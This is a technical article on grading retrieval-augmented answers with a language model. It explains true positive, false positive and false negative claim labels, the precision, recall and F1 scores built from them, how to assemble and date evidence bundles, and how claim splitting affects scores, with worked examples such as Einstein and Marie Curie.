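# Using a language model to grade its own answer against retrieved evidence: true positive, false positive and false negative labels, and how far to trust them

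## The task, the three labels and the scores computed from them

On its own, a large language model answers questions from what it retained in training, which excludes later events and covers rarely mentioned facts badly. The standard remedy, described in *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), is retrieval-augmented generation. A search step fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents, and the model writes its answer with those passages as input. The passages help, but the model can still make claims they don't support. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's document summaries contained something unfaithful to the document.

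One way to catch such sentences is to give a language model the finished answer and the passages, and ask it to mark what the answer got right, what it asserted without support and what it left out. This model is the grader, which much of the literature calls an LLM judge. In self-grading, or self-critique, the model that wrote the answer also grades it. This is easy to set up, but the model may rate its own output too highly, a tendency called self-preference. The grader receives the passages as a numbered evidence bundle and must base its labels only on that bundle.

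The unit of grading is the claim, a short statement from the answer or the evidence that a grader can check in one go. Grading whole paragraphs or sentences would be too crude, because most paragraphs and many sentences mix sound and unsound material. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

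### Support and truth

A claim is supported if the evidence bundle states or implies it, and true if it matches the world. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls these two properties faithfulness (consistency with the source) and factuality (agreement with the world). It notes that some earlier researchers lost the distinction by treating the source as the fact.

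*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a passage can be wrong. An answer that repeats the error is then supported but false. A claim can also be true even though the retrieved evidence doesn't establish it. For example, one document in Ding and colleagues' dataset reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. He did win six, but a reader can only conclude this from the document by knowing that Masters champions receive a green jacket.

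Ding and colleagues put this in logical terms. Let D be the document, E the rest of the world's knowledge and s a sentence.

- D implies s: the sentence is supported.
- D implies the negation of s: the sentence contradicts the document.
- D implies neither, but D and E together imply s: the sentence is "Out-Dependent", like the one about the Masters.
- D implies neither, and adding E doesn't yield s: the sentence is fabricated.

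In a dataset of 2,044 sentences, Out-Dependent sentences made up about 9% of the output, averaged over the models tested. A grader that accepts only what the bundle states or implies will reject all of them, though most readers would accept them. Graders may disagree about such sentences because they know different things. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gave the field a formal definition of when a statement is attributable to identified sources. The definition relies on idealisations such as a "generic speaker", which the paper acknowledges have to be relaxed in practice. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in background and expertise, so the Masters sentence looks fully supported only to someone who follows golf.

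A claim is also supported only relative to a particular source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a claim as supported when a checking model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 that the cited source entails it. A system can score well on this measure while citing the wrong sources, and the measure does not test whether the answer is accurate.

### Labels for single claims

The three labels borrow their names from the statistics of classification:

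- **True positive (TP):** a claim in the answer that the evidence supports.
- **False positive (FP):** a claim in the answer that the evidence contradicts or does not support.
- **False negative (FN):** a fact in the evidence that the answer should have stated and did not.

The usual example comes from *Answer Correctness*, a page in the documentation for Ragas, the software library that grew out of the 2023 paper. The reference text is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany", and the answer being graded says he was born in Spain in 1879. The year is a true positive (TP), Spain is a false positive (FP) and Germany is a false negative (FN).

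*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that grading needs three labels, rather than just supported and unsupported, because the answer and the evidence are compared in both directions. A claim in the answer with no match in the evidence is an unsupported assertion (false positive, FP), and a claim in the evidence with no match in the answer is an omission (false negative, FN). When two claims match, only the answer's claim gets a label (true positive, TP), so the grader doesn't count the same agreement twice.

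A contradiction therefore counts as two errors. Naming Spain is an FP because the evidence doesn't support it, and leaving out Germany is an FN. If the answer had given both facts correctly and added that Einstein played the violin, the addition would be only an FP, because no required fact would be missing. Whether a wrong country counts twice also depends on the question. If someone had asked only for the year of birth, the answer would not have needed to include Germany, and Spain would be only an FP.

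That proviso matters more with retrieved passages than in the documentation's example. Ragas compares the answer with a reference answer, which was written in advance and contains roughly what a good answer should, so every unmatched claim in the reference can count as an omission. Retrieved passages contain mostly material that the question didn't ask for. Somebody has to decide which of their facts the answer should have included, which is one reason omissions are harder to detect than unsupported claims.

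Classification normally has a fourth label, the true negative. For single claims, it would cover every statement the answer rightly did not make, such as that Einstein was born in Peru or that he was born in 1880. Accuracy, the share of all cases handled correctly, has no meaning at this level because it requires counting these statements, and there is no end to them.

### Precision, recall and F1

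The usual scores avoid the missing cell. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, another page of the same documentation, defines them in the standard way:

```
Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
Recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
F1        = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)
          = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))
```

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that hold up, and recall is the share of the required facts that the answer delivered. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. For Einstein in Spain, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. Small changes to the answer show how the scores respond:

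| Answer, checked against "born in 1879 in Germany" | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Germany in 1879 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Born in Germany in 1879; played the violin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Born in 1879 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Born in Spain in 1879 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Leaving out the country scores better than getting it wrong, which seems appropriate. The third row has the same pattern as an example from Ragas, in which the response places the Eiffel Tower in Paris but omits the height given in the reference. Precision is 1.0, so it doesn't reveal the omission, but F1 is 0.67.

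Ispas and colleagues include a longer example in their grading prompt. The answer claims that nuclear fission powers the sun and that the sun's primary function is to provide light. The reference contains five statements, the first of which is that the sun runs on fusion. The fission claim is an FP and the missing fusion statement is an FN, so one mistake is again counted twice. The claim about light is a TP, and the other four reference statements are FNs. With one TP, one FP and five FNs, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.17 and F1 is 0.25.

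However, this worked example breaks the prompt's own rule that a reference statement supporting a claim in the answer must not be labeled FN. The answer's claim about light is labeled TP because the reference mentions light, yet the reference statement that the sun provides heat and light is labeled FN. Removing that FN raises F1 to 0.29. A grader learning from this prompt could follow either the rule or the example.

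Which score to report depends on which errors matter to the reader of the answer. Ispas and colleagues use recall for correctness, because someone who asks for Einstein's country of birth loses little if the model adds Germany's population. They regard F1 as the harsher measure, suited to cases where the answer should match the reference closely. Min and colleagues score only precision, and they acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of their requests for a biography, and its score of 58.3% excludes those refusals. Some published scores also include other measures. Ragas' answer-correctness score, for example, is a weighted average of F1 and how similar the answer and the reference are in meaning, so it can't be read as F1.

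### Labels for a whole answer

When the item to label is a complete answer to one question, a fourth label, true negative, is possible. If the evidence doesn't contain the answer, a model that withholds one is correct, and a grader can count these cases.

| | The evidence holds the answer | The evidence does not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the right answer | True positive | (cannot occur) |
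| Model gives a wrong or unsupported answer | False positive | False positive |
| Model withholds or misses the answer | False negative | True negative |

*Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used labels of this kind to assess a system that extracts information from chemistry articles on 35 guiding questions. A doctoral student in the field checked 25 articles by hand, which gave 875 items. If an article did not address a question and the model's output reflected that, the item was a true negative. Incomplete extractions counted as false negatives, and anything that went beyond the article counted as a false positive.

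They report an accuracy of 95.77%, a precision of 100% and a recall of 57.47%, based on 50 TPs, 37 FNs, no FPs and 788 true negatives. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore comes from questions that the article did not address. When there was something to extract, the model missed some or all of it more than 40% of the time. They cared most about avoiding fabrication and openly tolerated omissions, so the absence of FPs mattered most for their purpose, but quoting the accuracy without the recall would still be misleading.

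Recall means slightly different things at the answer level and the claim level. Suppose a model answers ten questions, all answerable from the bundle, and gets five wrong. With one label per answer, that makes five TPs, five FPs and no FNs, so recall is 1.0. Claim-level grading would also add an FN for each wrong answer, because the correct one is missing, and recall would fall to 0.5.

### Three uses of "false positive"

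In the scheme above, a false positive is a fault in the answer. Research on error detection often uses the same term for a fault in the grader. There, a "positive" means that the grader has found an error, so a false positive is a correct claim that the grader flagged as wrong. The term has a third meaning in tests of whether a grader can recognise correct answers, where a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepted as correct. Ispas and colleagues run such a test in the same paper that defines TP, FP and FN for statements.

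The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid this confusion. A false alarm occurs when the grader rejects a correct claim or answer, for example by marking Einstein's birth in 1879 as unsupported. A miss occurs when it accepts a wrong claim or answer, such as Spain, or fails to notice an omission, such as Germany.

### From self-evaluation to outside evidence

Early experiments often asked models to judge their own answers without any evidence to check them against. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters a question and their own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability assigned to "true". At the largest size, answers that got more than 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, the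 probabilities clustered near 50%, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. The researchers suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

The same paper describes models trained to predict whether they would be able to answer a given question. One example suggests that evidence could change these predictions. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the predicted chance was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question.

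A month earlier, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had already trained models to criticise summaries with the source passage in view. People looking for flaws in the summaries found about 50% more when they were shown these criticisms. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, they caught it 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without. Most of the criticisms concerned coverage, which roughly corresponds to the FN label, and a smaller share concerned accuracy, which corresponds to FP.

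In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (October 2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. After one round of review, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, mostly because it abandoned correct answers. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school mathematics problems. Earlier studies had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. These are old models doing reasoning tasks with no sources to consult, so the result is evidence about unaided self-judgement but only weak evidence about comparing an answer with a passage.

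By then, other groups were already using outside evidence. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let a model search Google before criticising its own answer, and ran the same procedure without search as a control. On 500 questions from each of three datasets, up to three rounds of correction raised ChatGPT's score by an average of 7.7 points with search and 2.3 points without it. The older text-davinci-003 gained 5.6 points with search and lost 0.03 without it. The score was an F1 for short answers, which conventionally measures word overlap with the expected answer and differs from F1 over claims.

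*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains the answering model to do the check itself. GPT-4 labelled examples, a smaller critic model learned to imitate those labels, and the critic then added its judgements to the answering model's training text. The trained model marks each segment it writes as fully, partially or not supported by a retrieved passage, and uses the marks to choose between candidate segments. It also marks relevance and usefulness, but does not list missing facts. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG as a baseline.

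The method of Es and colleagues needs no special training. A language model splits the answer into statements, then judges in a second prompt whether the passages support each one. The faithfulness score is the share of statements supported, which is the same as precision. Using GPT-3.5, the method agreed with human annotators on which of two answers was more faithful 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT gave each answer a mark out of ten. The comparison was easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that had seen the relevant Wikipedia page and the other from a model that had not, and the questions were drawn from only 50 pages. The paper had no label for omissions, which was added with the library's later metrics.

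This style of grading is still in use. *ragR* (2026), a package for it in the statistical language R, compared a model's judgements with those of two human annotators on three document collections. The model's judgements generally matched the annotators', but differed more on which statements were unsupported, and those are the statements the FP label is meant to mark.

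## Choosing the evidence the grader sees

A gap in the evidence bundle produces wrong labels even when the grader makes no mistake. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates such gaps with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, another gives his year of birth, 1969, and a third mentions an award that the film won in 2019. Suppose the search misses only the passage with his year of birth. If the answer says 1969, it is correct, but the grader marks it as a false positive (FP) because nothing in the bundle supports it. If the answer names the director but leaves out the year, it fails to answer the question, but the grader reports no false negative (FN) because the year isn't in the bundle either.

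Assembling a bundle involves five steps:

1. Search for passages that answer the question, then search separately for claims in the answer that those passages don't cover.
2. Number the passages and keep their original wording.
3. Record the source and date of each passage.
4. Check whether the passages, taken together, can settle the question.
5. Decide how to treat claims on which the passages disagree.

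### Grading with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, measured how much the evidence matters in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by changing what the graders saw while keeping the graders and prompts the same. One of their cases comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved material, in which human annotators marked the errors. A user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the passages did not give enough information. The grader flagged no errors in any of three runs when it saw only this answer. When it also saw the passages, it cited one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

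Their most direct test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. The graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they accepted. Chance is 0.5. The three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst grader with the document did far better than the best grader without it, although the models' list prices differ 10- to 17-fold. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on all 11 datasets, and the share of supported claims it wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%.

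Other models might still grade well without the source, since the three graders tested cover a narrow range of ability, as Kumar and colleagues note. The source also helped much less in some settings. On HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct outputs with fabricated ones, it raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader could not use a source that long.

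Giving the grader more context did not always help when the source was missing. On HaluEval's short questions, Gemini scored 0.790 when it saw only the answer and 0.645 when it also saw the question. It rejected 20% of the correct answers without the question and 54% with it. The question may have led the model to recall its own answer and treat any difference from it as an error, but the experiment can't confirm this because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

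Before the runs, the three authors wrote down 37 predictions and divided them into 83 testable clauses. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met their set threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from a theory of control systems failed. The predictions that held up were mostly simple contrasts, such as the gap between grading with and without the source. Outsiders could not check the record of these predictions when the paper came out, because it was in a private repository.

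### Wrong, diluted and shortened sources

Another experiment tested whether the grader needs the correct source or benefits from any text. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 250 RAGTruth answers that contained errors and 50 that did not. In one condition, it received a source of the same length from another item. In others, it received the correct source mixed with irrelevant documents.

| What the grader saw besides the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
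|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| A wrong document of equal length | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |
| The true source and 2 irrelevant documents | 90.3% | not reported |
| The true source and 5 irrelevant documents | 88.7% | not reported |
| The true source and 10 irrelevant documents | 87.3% | not reported |

When given the wrong document, the grader caught more real errors only because it flagged more text, and false alarms rose by 69%. Irrelevant documents did much less damage as long as the true source was among them, so including a doubtful passage is usually safer than leaving out one that may be needed.

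The figures for errors found are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact results because they depend on a small language model to judge whether each complaint refers to an error the annotators had marked. In a related run on 400 answers, Kumar and colleagues also applied a stricter rule based on quoted words, and the grader found 92% of the errors with the source and 95% without it. This rule counts an error as found if the grader quotes the faulty words, even when the complaint is about something else, so it favours a grader that quotes heavily. The LLM-AggreFact comparison uses the annotators' labels directly, so it doesn't depend on matching complaints to errors.

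A grader may also not need most of a long source to check an answer. For 166 RAGTruth answers to questions, the researchers selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim, or 11% of the text. With only these sentences, Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the test missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. When the grader received the source without those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. This is the *Parasite* problem on a larger scale, because true claims look invented when the sentences that support them are removed.

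Pre-selecting evidence did not solve the difficulty with long documents. On HaluEval's summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.692 with the whole document and 0.680 with pre-selected evidence. Asking the grader to restate the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy more, from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were largely faithful. This is a reason to give the grader the original wording rather than a summary.

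Selecting sentences by their closeness to the answer can also keep the grader from finding omissions. If the answer ignored an important sentence in the source, that sentence may not be close to any of the answer's claims, and the selection would then drop the evidence the grader needs. This experiment could not reveal the problem because RAGTruth's annotators marked faulty text in the answers, and a missing fact leaves no text to mark.

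### Searching for the question

A search can find omissions only if it starts from the question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes FactForm, a grader for short answers that searches this way. A language model reads only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia queries. The system keeps about 4,000 characters from the top results, choosing passages by the words they share with the question and the queries. A second call to the model condenses these passages into a short factual note with sources, or returns "none" if they do not settle the question. The search doesn't use the answer, so the answer can't bias it towards passages that happen to agree. The grader can also reuse the note for every answer to that question.

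A search based on the question can miss evidence for claims in the answer that go beyond the question. Suppose someone asks where Einstein was born, and the answer adds that he played the violin. If the passages about his birthplace don't mention the violin, the grader would mark a true claim as an FP. A second search can look for evidence on such claims. Its results should be used only to check those claims, not to expand the list of facts the answer should contain, because the question didn't ask for those facts.

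Each passage needs a number, a source and a date. The number lets the grader identify the passage behind each label. False alarms fell when Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint. The date matters because facts change. Feng and colleagues warn that their notes reflect Wikipedia at the time of the search, while a question may refer to another time. If a 2019 page lists 400 employees for a company and a 2026 page lists 650, an answer of 400 to a question about its current size is wrong. A grader that sees only the older page, without its date, would mark that answer as a true positive (TP).

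### Checking that the bundle can settle the question

Semantic search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, gives no warning when the answer isn't in its collection. It returns the closest passages it has, however poor they are. Chen and colleagues distinguish three problems:

- The passages cover one part of the question but leave out another, as in the *Parasite* example.
- The passages are on topic, but none of them contains an answer.
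- The answer depends on several passages together, and none of them is enough alone.

The last problem means that approving passages one at a time isn't enough. *SURE-RAG* (2026) therefore checks the whole set and gives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or insufficient. When a question needs a chain of facts, removing one required passage changes the verdict from supported to insufficient. Changing the answer so that it conflicts with the evidence changes the verdict to refuted. The FP label covers both failures, but it's useful to record which one occurred, because a refuted claim points to a fault in the answer, while an unsupported one may only mean that the search missed some evidence.

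Simple checks do not detect insufficient evidence well. Chen and colleagues tested how often a method ranks a sufficient set of evidence above a similar but insufficient one, where chance would score 0.5. Counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when people had written the questions about the passage itself.

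Language models do better, but not reliably. When asked directly whether the context is sufficient, GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 across six datasets. Depending on the dataset, it gave both sets the same verdict in 26% to 57% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half a success. A specialised method, RINSE, averaged 0.837. It combines a check that the passages cover each part of the question, a check for text that could be an answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the passages together.

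Letting the model that writes the answer decide whether to answer is riskier. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. When RINSE decided whether to call the models, the average share of these questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share answered among questions with enough evidence also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

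A checker can also lean towards caution. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the checking model in *S2G-RAG* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 6.44%, where a false positive is an insufficient evidence set that the model accepted. It judged 31.60% of the sufficient sets to be insufficient. Erring towards caution is better for grading, since an unnecessary second search takes time and money, while an undetected gap leads to wrong labels.

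A model can also get good results when some of the evidence is missing. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) contains 2,250 synthetic bookkeeping cases in which a model must explain why a payment does not match a company's records. The model chooses one of 15 kinds of fault, or reports that there is none. Ghawate planted the faults, so the benchmark can list the records that each diagnosis requires and score the evidence separately from the answer.

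GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed the same cases using two retrieval methods. Searching for records with similar text found an average of 0.83% of the required records, and the model's accuracy was 2.05%. Following the recorded links between invoices, payments and ledger entries found 77.70%, and accuracy rose to 72.44%. The text search was deliberately basic, without keyword matching or other common improvements, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the best available text search would perform.

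The model made most of its correct diagnoses without complete evidence. Of the 437 cases for which the linked search could run, it was right in 254 with records missing and in 64 with sufficient records. The evidence it returned passed the strictest test in 5.72% of cases, although every record it cited was real. Ghawate cautions that the test may demand more than a diagnosis needs. The model may also have used shortcuts from partial patterns, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A grader could also reach correct labels from incomplete evidence, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the bundle was sufficient.

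Some faults in the benchmark are missing records, which no search can return. In all 28 test cases where a bank transaction had no counterpart in the company's accounts, the linked search failed to provide the evidence. Ghawate proposes explicit checks for an expected counterpart. The result of each check could go into the bundle as a numbered item, along with the records it covered.

### When passages conflict

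Two passages that seem to disagree may both be right, because they may describe different years, different versions of a document or different people with the same name. The recorded dates and sources often show whether this is so. For instance, the employee figures from 2019 and 2026 conflict only without their dates.

If a real conflict between sources remains, the grader needs a rule for handling it. Otherwise it can find support for either side and may label the same claim differently each time. One option is to rank the sources in advance, for example by putting the current text of a law above a newspaper's account of it. When there is no good basis for a ranking, the claim can get a separate "disputed" label and be left out of the counts. If the answer states one side as settled, the grader could still mark that certainty as a false positive, because the evidence as a whole doesn't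 establish it.

A disputed point should not become a required fact either, because an answer shouldn't receive an FN for leaving out something the evidence doesn't establish. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, follow a similar rule when they turn transcripts of medical consultations into lists of facts. If the transcript is garbled, ambiguous or contradictory on some point, they don't list that point as a confident fact. They introduced the rule mainly to deal with speech-recognition errors, but the reasoning also applies to conflicting passages.

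### Source passages or a reference answer

Many evaluations already have a reference answer for each question that is shorter than the source. Whether it can serve as evidence depends on how many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which annotators labelled individual sentences as factual or not. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 632 sentences from 310 summaries, with and without the original article and a correct human-written summary.

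| What the grader saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The grader did no better with the reference summary alone than with no evidence. Adding the summary to the article removed most of the article's benefit, although the summary contained no errors that would explain this. With both texts, the grader found 93% of the faulty sentences, compared with 84% with the article alone, but it rejected more than twice as many correct ones. Two repeat runs gave almost the same results.

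This is probably because a summary includes only part of its source. Suppose an article about a flood reports the number of people evacuated and the cost of repairs, and the reference mentions only the evacuation. A summary that gives the cost is faithful to the article, but a grader comparing it with the reference finds no support for the cost and marks it as an FP. The grader seems to have relied on the reference even when it also had the article, which would have supported the claim. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test it directly.

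On HaluEval's short questions, which have one correct answer each, the reference helped. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither text, 0.852 with the supporting passage and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the passage raised the score by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage over the passage comes from the test itself, where a correct answer repeats the reference and so is easy to accept. The share of fabricated answers that the grader caught is a fairer comparison, and it differed less. It was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. When only one answer is acceptable, a difference from the reference usually means an error, whereas a summary can differ from its reference in many harmless ways.

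This distinction rests on evidence from one grader and two datasets, and the researchers added the short-question test after their planned experiments. Still, the explanation fits both results. For open-ended answers, it is safer to base the labels on the source passages.

### Errors and gaps in the references

A reference can also be wrong about its own source. Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, needed a dependable list of facts to test whether graders notice omissions. They first considered the notes clinicians wrote for two public collections of simulated consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. A language model compared 98 of these notes with the transcripts and listed the differences. It counted a difference as material if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient's condition.

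All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Of the 1,030 discrepancies of any severity in PriMock57, 574 were missing facts and 345 were graded "critical". Some notes turned a tentative remark into a firm conclusion, as when a clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. After the researchers had the notes repaired and checked again, 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

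The figure of 100% partly reflects the method, because a single model did the auditing under a strict standard and the PriMock57 notes are brief by design, so they leave things out. In a separate test, though, the same extraction method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for other consultations, so the model was at least good at finding what a transcript contains. A grader that used the original notes as evidence would mark a true claim as a false positive whenever the note had left it out, and would miss any omission the answer shared with the note.

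References for short factual questions are easier to write, but they have gaps too. Feng and colleagues compared exact matching against a list of accepted answers with human judgements on 141 answers. Matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. Some of the rejected answers were worded differently from the reference, some were missing from an incomplete list, and in other cases the reference was partly wrong.

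A language model can recognise a reference answer in different wording, but it can't tell from the list of reference answers alone that the list is incomplete. Feng and colleagues examined this with EVOUNA, a set of answers from five systems with labels based on references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong. Their development data included 26 answers that were labelled incorrect in EVOUNA but that the annotators judged correct. Graders given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while graders given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

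FactForm therefore accepts an answer that matches the reference and contains no material error, and consults its retrieved note when there is no match. Feng and colleagues tested it on 384 new answers with human labels, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader. It scored correct answers an average of 0.082 below full marks, compared with 0.198 below for the best grader that used only references. But it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 for the other grader, because a loosely worded note can seem to support a wrong answer.

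On the answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the simpler grader was more accurate than FactForm and cost less, at about $0.0008 per answer against $0.0034. When the references are complete and up to date, retrieving more evidence may not be worth the cost.

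## Splitting the answer into claims and labelling each one

Once the evidence bundle is ready, the grader has to compare it with the answer. Ispas and colleagues divide this work among three components. A simplifier splits the texts into short statements, an evaluator labels the statements, and a parser collects the labels and calculates the score. A language model does the splitting and labelling. Adapted to retrieved passages, the procedure is:

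1. Split the answer into claims. The splitter sees the question and the whole answer, so it can replace pronouns with names.
2. Split the evidence in the same way, and mark the facts that the answer should have included.
3. Compare each claim in the answer with the evidence. Label it TP if the evidence supports it and FP if it doesn't.
4. Compare each required fact with the answer. Label it FN if it supports none of the answer's claims, and leave it unlabelled if it does support one.
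5. Extract the labels with code, count them and compute the scores.

Step 3 should use the whole bundle, and step 4 should use only the required facts. Otherwise, a supported detail that the question didn't ask for would count as a false positive.

The failures in steps 3 and 4 need separate labels because a false positive has to be removed from the answer or corrected, while a false negative has to be added to it.

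### A worked example

Suppose someone asks when and where Marie Curie was born, and in which years she won her Nobel Prizes. The evidence contains four required facts: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won the physics prize in 1903, and she won the chemistry prize in 1911. The answer makes five claims:

| Claim in the answer | What the evidence contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | The same fact | TP |
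| Curie was born in 1867 | The same fact | TP |
| Curie won the physics prize in 1903 | The same fact | TP |
| Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921 | A different year, 1911 | FP |
| Curie had two daughters | Nothing on the subject | FP |

Three of the four required facts support a claim in the answer. The fourth, the 1911 chemistry prize, doesn't, so it is an FN. With three TPs, two FPs and one FN, precision is 3/5 (0.60), recall is 3/4 (0.75) and F1 is 0.67. Curie did have two daughters, so the second FP is a true claim that the bundle doesn't support.

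Now suppose the splitter keeps "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" as a single claim on both sides. The texts and the grader's judgements are unchanged, but there are only two TPs, and F1 falls to 0.57. Finer splitting can raise the score. If the splitter separates the fact that Curie won the chemistry prize from the year she won it, the answer gains a TP for the prize and still has one FP for the year.

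| How the splitter divides the texts | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Birthplace and birth year merged | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Chemistry prize separated from its year | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Splitting the answer and the evidence to different levels of detail also distorts recall, because TPs are claims in the answer and FNs are facts in the evidence. If the splitter separates Warsaw from 1867 in the answer but not in the evidence, recall is still 0.75, although the answer now covers only two of the three required facts. Using the same instructions for both texts makes this less likely. For similar reasons, the survey *Mycelium* (2026) concludes that claim-level results from different splitting methods are not directly interchangeable, even when the methods check claims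 in similar ways.

### Atomicity and coverage

Atomicity, one of two Ragas settings that control the split, sets how finely the splitter divides a sentence. For example, one sentence describes Einstein as a German theoretical physicist who developed relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics. High atomicity splits it into three claims, and low atomicity leaves it whole. Merging Curie's birthplace and birth year lowered the atomicity.

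Coverage sets how much of the sentence's content the claims include. Ragas' example describes Curie as a Polish and naturalised French physicist and chemist who did pioneering research on radioactivity. High coverage keeps all of this in four claims, while low coverage keeps only two, that she was a physicist and that she researched radioactivity.

The documentation recommends high settings for detailed analysis and low settings when only the key information matters, as in summaries. Low coverage of the answer is risky for error labelling. If an answer called Curie Hungarian, the splitter could drop her nationality, and the grader would never label the mistake an FP. Low coverage of the evidence can hide omissions in the same way.

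The right level of atomicity is harder to define. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence splits naturally into one claim per state, but a splitter could keep going until it reached "California exists". They see no clear stopping point, so they leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split.

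Splitting too little also causes errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a statement that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. Either part could be wrong while the other is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when its system left such statements whole, it tended to accept them on evidence for only one part. A reasonable rule is to split wherever one part could be right and another wrong, and to stop before the claims become trivial.

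### Common faults in splitting

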